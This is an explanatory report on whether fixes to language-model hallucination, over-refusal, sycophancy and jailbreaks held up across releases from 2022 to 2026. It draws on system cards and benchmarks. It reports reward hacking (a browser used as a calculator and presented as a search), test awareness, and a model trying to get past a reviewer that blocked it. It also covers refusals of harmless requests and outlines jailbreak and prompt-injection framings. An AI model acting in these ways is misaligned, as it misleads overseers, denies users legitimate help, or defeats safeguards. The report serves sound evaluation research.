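# Did fixes to language-model misbehavior last? The record from 2022 to 2026

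## How misbehavior is fixed and what counts as a lasting fix

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Companies have offered these models to the public as general assistants since OpenAI opened ChatGPT in late 2022, and a developer may put out several new versions, or releases, in a single year. Releases misbehave in ways their developers did not intend. When a developer finds out, it changes something and releases a new version. By autumn 2026 this has gone on for almost four years, long enough to check whether the changes lasted.

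Whether fixes last matters for safety as well as product quality, because some people expect AI to become safe through this same cycle of release, discovery and repair. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model built to attack the company's other models, calls this hope a "flywheel for safety", in which today's models help make tomorrow's more robust. This works only if fixes accumulate. If old faults return, or if repairing one fault causes another elsewhere, many rounds of the cycle may add little safety.

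### Four misbehaviors

A user asks when an obscure nineteenth-century landscape painter died, and the model replies that she died of pneumonia in Ghent in 1871, none of which is true. Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. A better response would have been an abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the information. Abstention complicates the measurement of factual errors, since a model can give fewer false answers by declining more often, without giving more correct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent falsely. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly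 and 26 percent falsely, and left about half unanswered.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. For example, a user might ask how to blow up a holiday photograph to poster size, and the model replies that it cannot help with explosives.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of truth or good advice. For example, a man tells a model that on Monday he will quit his job and put his savings into a café that serves only cold soup, and he asks for an honest opinion. The model calls the plan visionary and congratulates him on his courage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, also lists fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as forms of sycophancy.

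A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses to give a nerve gas recipe may provide it when asked to write a scene in a play where an old chemist dictates the recipe to an apprentice. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a strategy that works on a majority of the harmful requests in a given domain, so an attacker doesn't have to start afresh with each question.

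### One turn of the cycle

Every assistant begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Training adjusts the network's weights, a huge set of numerical values. The resulting base model contains much of the information the assistant will use, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline some of them.

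Those habits come from post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described the procedure in three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare answers the model has written, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. By 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it fitted the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users liked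 it. OpenAI explained that the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's resulting behavior.

If a model with these habits is in use and praises the cold-soup café, the developer may learn of it because the man presses the thumbs-down button or posts the exchange online. A red-teamer, a tester whose job is to provoke failures, may find the same fault before release. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes manual, automated and mixed red teaming, and the company uses the failures to evaluate and train models. GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer, sends a prompt, observes the response and revises its attack.

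The developer can then intervene in several parts of the product.

Retraining changes the weights. The developer can add examples of frank business advice to the fine-tuning data or reward frankness during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal. Adversarial training also changes the weights, using attacks as the training material. GPT-Red, an attacker model, was trained alongside a group of defending models. It was rewarded for causing failures, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting attacks while still completing their original tasks. Without the task requirement, a defender could become very hard to attack by doing nothing. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6 to counter prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that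 a model reads, such as an email or a web page, are meant to turn it against its user.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Adding a line that tells the model not to flatter takes only hours and doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI says system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in post-training.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. The main model can remain as easy to jailbreak as before. The system that Cunningham and Wei's team built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra,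 the company's flagship model since September 2026. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and a slower reasoning model decides what to block. Such filters suit narrow, recognizable dangers but seem unlikely to catch bad advice about cafés.

The developer can also withdraw the release and restore the previous version. This replaces the whole model, so the old version's faults return too.

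Whichever way the developer chooses, it then tests the candidate model. For ChatGPT in spring 2025, OpenAI listed offline tests on prepared questions, hands-on sessions with staff experts, safety tests that could block a launch, and A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination at the time, but it used them mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch.

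A more recent method replays real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how staff take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply, have the candidate model write a new one and search the results for faults. The company analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Its forecasts of how often a given fault would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst were off by a factor of around ten. The method cannot be expected to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so red-teaming is still needed to find rare but catastrophic failures.

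After a model is released, users report new misbehavior, though the next round of fixes has often begun by then. Before launching Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks known from earlier testing and found no material regressions, but its search for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI added mitigations for those and kept testing.

Fixes do not automatically carry over from one release to the next. According to OpenAI, each major ChatGPT update involves new post-training and often merges many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. A fix in the model's weights can therefore weaken unless the developer keeps using the training data, reward signal and test for that fix. Some filters also need rebuilding. Astra's safeguards include classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and OpenAI has to retrain them for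 each model because activation patterns differ between models.

### Four questions to ask of a fix

**Is the rate lower on the same test in later releases?** Running the same questions or attacks on several releases gives the most direct evidence available, but a developer may have trained on the test or on something close to it. The choice of items can also favor the newer model. If attacks were selected because they beat the old model, its successor can look better even if it just fails on different attacks. The fixed jailbreak test in the Astra card partly has this problem, since attacker models wrote its prompts to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI describes those models' low scores as expected. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training, so that the result would not reflect only familiar attacks.

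**Does the improvement hold on new inputs and against attackers who adapt?** Fresh questions and ordinary use are a fair test of fixes for factual errors and sycophancy. Fixes for jailbreaks need a harder test, because an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defenses. NIST, the US standards institute, points to public red-teaming competitions, where participants compete to develop new attacks, as a way to measure security against such attackers.

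An attack success rate means little without the set of attacks and the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this formula predicts. In its tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI counts Astra as successful over *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

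New inputs also matter because a model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labeled 5.4 percent of real traffic as a test, but it gave that label to almost all of the material from conventional, largely synthetic test sets. Good behavior on such sets may therefore not carry over to real use.

**Did another behavior get worse?** A developer can always reduce successful jailbreaks by making the model refuse more, but the model may then also refuse legitimate requests. A fix that reduces one misbehavior by worsening another is called a seesaw tradeoff. On dangerous biology prompts in the fixed jailbreak test, GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model related to Astra, refused 73.8 percent of attacks, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores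 may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

This tradeoff can be avoided. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, and these refusals, along with the computing they required, limited the classifiers' use. In a trial on live traffic, their successor flagged 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues report that it also held up better against human attackers than the other systems they tested. If these results hold outside the company's own trials, they are a joint improvement, meaning that one misbehavior falls without a rise in the one it usually trades against.

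**Did the same cause produce a failure in a new setting?** A developer may suppress a behavior without removing its cause. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, and graders make mistakes. A chat model can win approval by flattering the user, and an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, can win it by appearing to have done the job. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to cheat or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. One result in the GPT-5 series was "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. This is the hardest of the four questions to settle because tests seldom show why a model failed, so establishing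 that two failures share a cause takes an experiment or at least a good argument.

### Why figures from different years rarely form one series

Scores in a developer's system cards can be hard to compare over time because the tests change. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers to between 99.5 and 99.9 percent of prompts in a test of known jailbreaks. Thirteen months later, the Astra card reported refusal rates between 11.5 and 57 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, a later model, on its fixed jailbreak test. The newer test used different prompts that were made to be hard, so the two results do not show which model is more robust.

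In the Astra card, OpenAI warns against such graphs because policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. A change of policy alters what counts as a violation. The grader is often another language model, and a new one may mark the same answer differently. A model's name can also cover more than one version, so the comparison figures for an older model may come from a later version than the one OpenAI first launched.

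Small changes to a test can noticeably change the measured rate of misbehavior. In the first edition of the Astra card, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked its command was 5 percent. Nineteen days later, after what the company called a slight update of the test, it was 7.3 percent. A reader who compared the two figures from different cards might have reported that the misbehavior rate had risen by almost half.

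Developers also retire a test, ending its series of results, once recent models score close to perfect and the test no longer separates them. OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing its standard test of disallowed content for this reason, and by the time of Astra it had dropped two older prompt-injection tests as well. The replacements are deliberately built around cases where existing models still did poorly, so their error rates don't directly measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Estimates from real traffic come closer to that but drift as users and internal processing change, as OpenAI noted in its card for GPT-5.5. One poor score in the same card came from requests to translate offensive text, which the company's policy allows.

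Comparisons are safer within a single system card, where the developer usually runs the old and new models on the same test, or in outside tests that use the same questions for many releases. Both sources have gaps. Parv, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI concedes that the most informative evidence often rests on private conversations that outside evaluators generally cannot see, though they can replay public ones instead. When OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the estimated rates of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data.

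## Factual errors in tests repeated on successive models

The size of gpt-5-thinking-mini's improvement over its predecessor, o4-mini, on SimpleQA depends on the measure. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, fell slightly, from 24 to 22 percent, while the share answered wrongly fell from 75 to 26 percent. A third measure excludes correct answers and counts how often the model gave a false answer on the remaining questions instead of admitting that it didn't know. That rate fell from 99 percent (75 out of 76) to 33 percent (26 out of 78). Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, calls this third measure the hallucination rate. OpenAI uses the same name for the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the two companies' hallucination rates can't be compared directly.

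Most of the gain in this pair came from the newer model declining to answer more questions. It answered no more questions correctly than o4-mini, but it was selective about which ones it skipped. Discarding half of o4-mini's answers at random would have left about 12 right and 36 wrong per 100 questions. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. Its answers were still wrong more often than right, though OpenAI had designed the questions to be hard for ChatGPT.

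OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the two models to warn about leaderboards. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, on which o4-mini scores higher, so a developer who wants to rank high has a reason to build a model that guesses.

### What the developers reported

In its 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI tested models on tasks that required an answer based only on a supplied text, such as summarization. GPT-3 added information that was not in the text 41 percent of the time, and InstructGPT did so 21 percent of the time. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said the model scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests that staff had written to trip models up. Both gains are large, but they concern different faults, since a model can learn to stop adding invented details to a summary without learning any new facts about the world.

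The trend reversed in April 2025 on PersonQA, another OpenAI test, which asks about public figures. The earlier model o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), had given false answers 16 percent of the time. Its successor o3 did so 33 percent of the time, and the smaller o4-mini 48 percent. In the system card for the two newer models, OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. Accuracy rose from 47 percent for o1 to 59 percent for o3. If the accuracy and error rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37 percent of them, and o3 to only 8 percent. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world, and said that understanding the results would take more research.

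So o3 knew more than o1 and held back much less, at a time when OpenAI's hallucination tests did not directly block a launch.

The rate fell again that August with GPT-5. OpenAI tested it partly on prompts that call for long answers, using a grader that split each answer into single claims and checked each one. LongFact prompts ask about concepts or objects, and FActScore prompts ask for biographies. With web browsing off, OpenAI found that 1.1 and 1.4 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false on the two LongFact sets, and 3.7 percent were false in the biographies. For o3 the figures were 5.9, 7.9 and 24.2 percent. OpenAI reported that o3's error rate was also more than five times as high as gpt-5-thinking's with browsing on.

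But o3 had made more errors than GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers without reasoning first. GPT-4o had stayed below 8 percent on the same biographies. Much of the apparent progress from o3 to GPT-5 therefore reversed the rise in errors that came with the first reasoning models.

Web search makes a bigger difference than any of these changes of model, at least for questions with one short answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-5-thinking reached 95.1 percent on SimpleQA with search. Answering from memory, the same model family declined or missed most of these questions. There is little left to gain with search, because about 3 percent of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be faulty.

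OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often a model's reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, most clearly at the fast settings where it reasons least. This test is closer to ordinary use than a quiz is, and the second measure is a very direct check on whether a known fault is gone. The first is harder to interpret, because choosing conversations on which earlier models failed favors the new model. Users also flag only the errors they notice.

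Anthropic's most recent comparison is less favorable to the newer model. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. On a score that weighs right answers against wrong ones, it beat Sonnet 5 but trailed the other Claude models in the test. As with o1 and o3, though to a much smaller degree, the newer model attempted more questions and got some of the extra ones wrong.

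### What declining costs

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) ran two hallucination tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

One of the tests used facts about real people from Wikidata, a public database. Models had to give a birth date, a spouse, a doctoral advisor or a short biography, and a single wrong detail made the whole biography count as a hallucination. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had extremely low rates of false answers, but they declined almost ten times as often as the OpenAI reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. GPT-4o did best overall. In one exchange OpenAI quotes, Opus 4 was asked for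 a biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century American sculptor, and replied that it had no reliable information about her. o3 gave her birth name, her dates and an account of her busts of Lincoln, which OpenAI presents as an example of a correct answer.

The other test was SimpleQA without browsing. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 as for the two Claude models, so an answer from Claude was about as likely to be right as one from o3. The Claude models declined more questions, but this reduced right and wrong answers in roughly equal proportion. That is a weaker result than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, which had a ratio of 0.85, compared with 0.32 for o4-mini. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 declined 81 percent and got only a quarter of the rest right.

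This evidence supports only cautious conclusions. OpenAI wrote the SimpleQA questions to make ChatGPT fail, and OpenAI itself warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from tests that each company built for its own models. It also suggested that models tuned to work with a browser may do worse without one.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models up to 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 tended to guess when it didn't know the answer, while the small GPT-5 models tended to abstain. Li wanted to estimate how much each model had stored and didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing gave a model an advantage over abstaining. Li warns that in models with heavy safety training, a policy of declining to answer can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge.

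### The same questions for every developer's models

A test avoids several of these problems if it counts right, wrong and declined answers separately and outsiders run it on every new release. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test at Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions, taken from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its right answers minus its wrong ones per 100 questions. Declined answers count as zero, so a model scores below zero if it gives more wrong answers than right ones.

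Most models scored below zero when the test appeared in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 had a positive score. Artificial Analysis's launch notes (2025) report that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. No model combined the two, which is why even the top scores were close to zero.

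Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that month, took first place with a net score of 13. It had much more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its hallucination rate was the same 88 percent. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives its accuracy as 54 percent. Of every 100 questions, then, it failed to answer 46 correctly and gave false answers to 88 percent of those, or about 40. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar advance on its own FACTS tests, where Gemini 3 Pro made 35 percent fewer errors than its predecessor when answering from memory and 55 percent fewer with search. A model like this gives fewer false answers because it can answer more questions correctly, but it is no more likely than before to decline questions it cannot answer correctly.

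Over the following ten months, both parts improved. The highest accuracy rose from 54 percent, for Gemini 3 Pro, to 57 percent, for GPT-5.5, in Artificial Analysis's spring standings, and then to 67 percent in September. By then, the best net scores Artificial Analysis listed were 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and 43, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is the most informative in this series. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both models at their highest effort setting and found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 percent without a loss of accuracy. If accuracy held steady or rose, the number of wrong answers fell by about 45 percent or more. The 2025 comparison of Claude and o3 showed no such joint improvement.

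Sol's 92 percent matters as much as Astra's 51. In September 2025, OpenAI published an essay on why models guess and claimed that its latest models hallucinated less. Yet in 2026 Sol, its leading model, still gave false answers to 92 percent of the questions it could not get right. The small GPT-5 model's 33 percent on SimpleQA comes from a different test, so the two figures do not prove a relapse. They do show that OpenAI's later models did not all keep the readiness to abstain that one earlier model had shown.

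In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved its *AA-Omniscience* test to version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent.

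Fable's figures work out to 22 wrong answers per 100 questions (68 − 46). Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers can be calculated from its published hallucination rate of 11 percent. If *r* is the number of right answers per 100 questions, then *r* − 0.11 × (100 − *r*) = 54, so the model gave about 59 right answers and about 5 wrong ones.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
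|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AA-Omniscience v1 | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

(Numbers are per 100 questions and rounded. "Neither" includes partly correct answers. Only rows from the same version of the same test are comparable.)

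Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives more than four times as many false answers. Which model is better depends on the user. A researcher who will check everything may prefer Fable for its nine extra right answers, while a clinic that will not check should prefer Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but is not among the top three by net score. These figures imply that Argon gets fewer than half of the questions right and gives only two or three wrong answers in 100.

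Developers could have trained on the questions that Artificial Analysis made public, which would inflate the results. The company compared scores on public and private questions for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so any training on the public ones raised scores very little.

Part of this rise in knowledge probably has little to do with fixes. Li found that a model's recall of obscure facts closely follows its size. Among 100 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with known release dates, the date made no detectable difference once size was taken into account. Li argues that reasoning skill can be packed into ever smaller models, but that a model still has to store each obscure fact, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Li's favorite test question is about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a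 Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones from a single year. It didn't invent names because it knew the real ones, and it might well have invented them for a more obscure contest.

### Invented software and unsupported citations

A model can answer a quiz question with "I don't know", but that isn't an option for much of what people ask. There is less evidence that models have improved on those requests.

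Programmers install ready-made software, called packages, by name from a public registry. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who guesses the name can register a malicious package under it, and anyone who follows the model's advice could then install it. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. Invented names made up 5.2 percent of all package mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59 percent.

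Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected almost 200,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The rates ran from 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best result had not improved after two years of new models. The main change was at the high end of the range, where DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, no longer stood out, with a rate of 4.80 percent.

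The comparison has weaknesses, some favoring the older models and some the newer. Churilov tested small, cheap models and not the strongest ones of that spring, and ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The flagship models might well have done better. The prompts had been public since the original study, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, though this did not visibly help. Churilov also found that the earlier way of checking names had been too harsh. It relied on outdated lists, and it counted some correct lines of code as errors because a package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Spracklen's team had used a version of the older method, so the 2024 rates may be somewhat too high. If so, the newer models compare less well with the older ones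 than they seem to.

Here too the ranking depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented package names per package mentioned, but the lowest per piece of code requested, at 2.15 percent. It declined almost a third of the requests or returned no usable code for them.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. The danger is real but so far modest. About 1 percent of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

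Fan and colleagues tested another task in which a mistake is easy to miss. They wrote 950 opening questions on court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model play a user who asks follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then fetched the cited documents and checked their full text. Outside the programming questions, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the test's answers should not change over time.

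Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60 percent of claims without web search and about 30 percent with it, and GPT-5.2-thinking with search was also near 30 percent. By contrast, gpt-5-thinking with search had scored within a few points of perfect on SimpleQA. Search helps a model find a real document, but the model can still attribute claims to the document that aren't in it. Error rates rose in later turns of a conversation because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Letting a model reason before answering reduced errors, but longer reasoning did not reliably reduce them further.

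The exact error rate is uncertain. On a sample of about 120 claims, the automated judge agreed with human readers on 88 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. A larger limitation is that the results come from a single point in time. They show that a serious kind of error survived years of work on hallucination, but not whether it is becoming less common.

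### Which errors fell

Language models now give fewer false answers to self-contained questions, but one of the two causes of this improvement has lasted better than the other. Developers have mostly kept their gains in knowledge. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose through three successive sets of standings, and even o3, the worst regression on record, gave more correct answers than the model it replaced. Search has reduced errors more, nearly eliminating them on short questions whose answers are on the web, provided the model actually searches.

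Restraint in guessing has been much less stable. OpenAI's o1 showed a fair amount of it, o3 lost most of it, the small GPT-5 model regained it, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed very little by Artificial Analysis' measure. Astra's improvement is large and came without a loss of accuracy, but it has appeared in only one release, and guessing still raises a model's place in accuracy rankings.

There is no good evidence that the best models have made fewer factual errors in longer work since 2024, and there is some evidence that they invent package names as often as before, possibly because abstaining is harder in such work. "I don't know" is a usable answer to someone asking for a date, but a program with a missing import doesn't run, and a legal memo with a blank where the precedent should be looks unfinished. Training a model to decline quiz questions may do little to make it leave such gaps.

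## Refusals of harmless requests in paired tests

Models also refuse requests because they seem dangerous, and researchers cannot tell from a single refusal rate whether models are refusing the right ones. To measure over-refusal, they need two groups of requests that look alike, one harmless and one harmful. A fix has worked if the model refuses fewer of the harmless requests and still refuses the harmful ones.

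### XSTest and OR-Bench

For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can sound unsafe. Some contain a word with a second meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Others mention violence in a video game or ask for a fictional character's password. The researchers changed as few words as possible to produce 200 harmful counterparts, such as a question about killing a person instead of a program. Two of them read each answer and marked it as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance. An answer that only suggested an alternative counted as a full refusal. They also tried a program that detects refusals by their typical opening phrases, but it misclassified GPT-4's advice on a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with "I'm sorry".

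An early model from the French company Mistral shows why paired tests need harmful questions as well as harmless ones. It fully refused only two of the 250 harmless questions (0.8 percent), compared with 6.4 percent for GPT-4. But it also fully refused less than a quarter of the harmful questions, and its answers included drug recipes and instructions for violent assault.

Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem, fully refusing 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refusing another 22 percent. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. After an early version of the paper and other criticism appeared, Meta dropped the system prompt it had recommended. Full refusals of harmless questions then fell to 14 percent, and the model still did not fully comply with any harmful one. Dropping the prompt did not remove the underlying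 cause, however. Llama 2 would now explain how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, but it refused to help a user beat a partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to react to words like "kill" and "beat" because they occurred mostly in harmful requests during its safety training.

XSTest soon became easy for newer models. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which gathers results for 81 models, now marks the test as saturated. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of requests to build a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and deception. Mixtral then rewrote each request in five ways that were meant to sound dangerous but be safe. For example, a question about breaking into a house became a question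 from someone who has lost the keys. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless. If they voted that it wasn't, a model without safety training answered it, and the request stayed in the test if the three models judged the answer safe.

Cui and colleagues built a set of 80,000 harmless prompts. They also made two smaller sets: about 1,000 especially hard prompts, drawn from those that at least three of six large models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts. They graded responses to the full set by searching for typical refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to grade responses to the smaller sets. The labels are good but debatable in places. The team estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the "harmless" prompts are harmful, but one of its own examples asks for misleading information about marginalized communities.

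Across 32 models, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

### One threshold and two error rates

A simple model explains why the two rates tend to move together. Suppose a language model scores each request for harmfulness and refuses any that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests have the same spread but a mean *d* standard deviations higher.

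To refuse 95 percent of harmful requests, the model needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below their mean. The share of harmless requests it refuses is then 1 − Φ(*d* − 1.645), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. At *d* = 2 the model refuses about 36 percent of harmless requests, at *d* = 3 about 9 percent, and at *d* = 4 about 1 percent.

A developer with a model at *d* = 2 may find it intolerable that the model refuses 36 percent of harmless requests. Raising the threshold can cut that to 9 percent, but the model will then refuse only 74 percent of harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to catch 99 percent of harmful requests raises refusals of harmless ones to 63 percent. Either change improves one rate and worsens the other. Improving both requires a larger *d*, which means a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones,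 perhaps because it takes in the whole sentence and not just the word "kill".

Real scores may not follow this distribution, and *d* depends on the prompts as well as the model, because closely matched pairs are harder to separate. Within one test, though, the two refusal rates can show whether a new release tells harmful requests from harmless ones better or has only become more or less cautious.

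### The corrections of 2023 and 2024

OR-Bench covers several families of models from the years when developers first tried to reduce over-refusal.

| Model | Harmless refused, full set | Harmless refused, hard set | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 43.8 | 97.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 34.7 | 57.4 | 94.7 |
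| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 2.4 | 38.4 | 92.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | – | 12.7 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2 | 37.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 3.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.2 | 9.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 88.0 | 99.4 |

(Percent of prompts, from Cui and colleagues. A dash marks models without a result on the full set.)

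Claude 2.1 was the most cautious of these models. On a small sample of 150 sensitive but harmless prompts and 150 harmful ones, Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page gives it a score of 0.5, the same as a program that refuses everything would get. Anthropic said it had reduced needless refusals in Claude 3, released in 2024, and results on the full set support this. Claude 3 Opus refused 9 percent of harmless prompts, down from 53 percent for Claude 2.1, and still refused 98 percent of harmful ones. The two smaller Claude 3 models refused about 21 percent of the harmless prompts. Claude 3 came close to improving on both measures, though all three models remained more cautious than most competitors.

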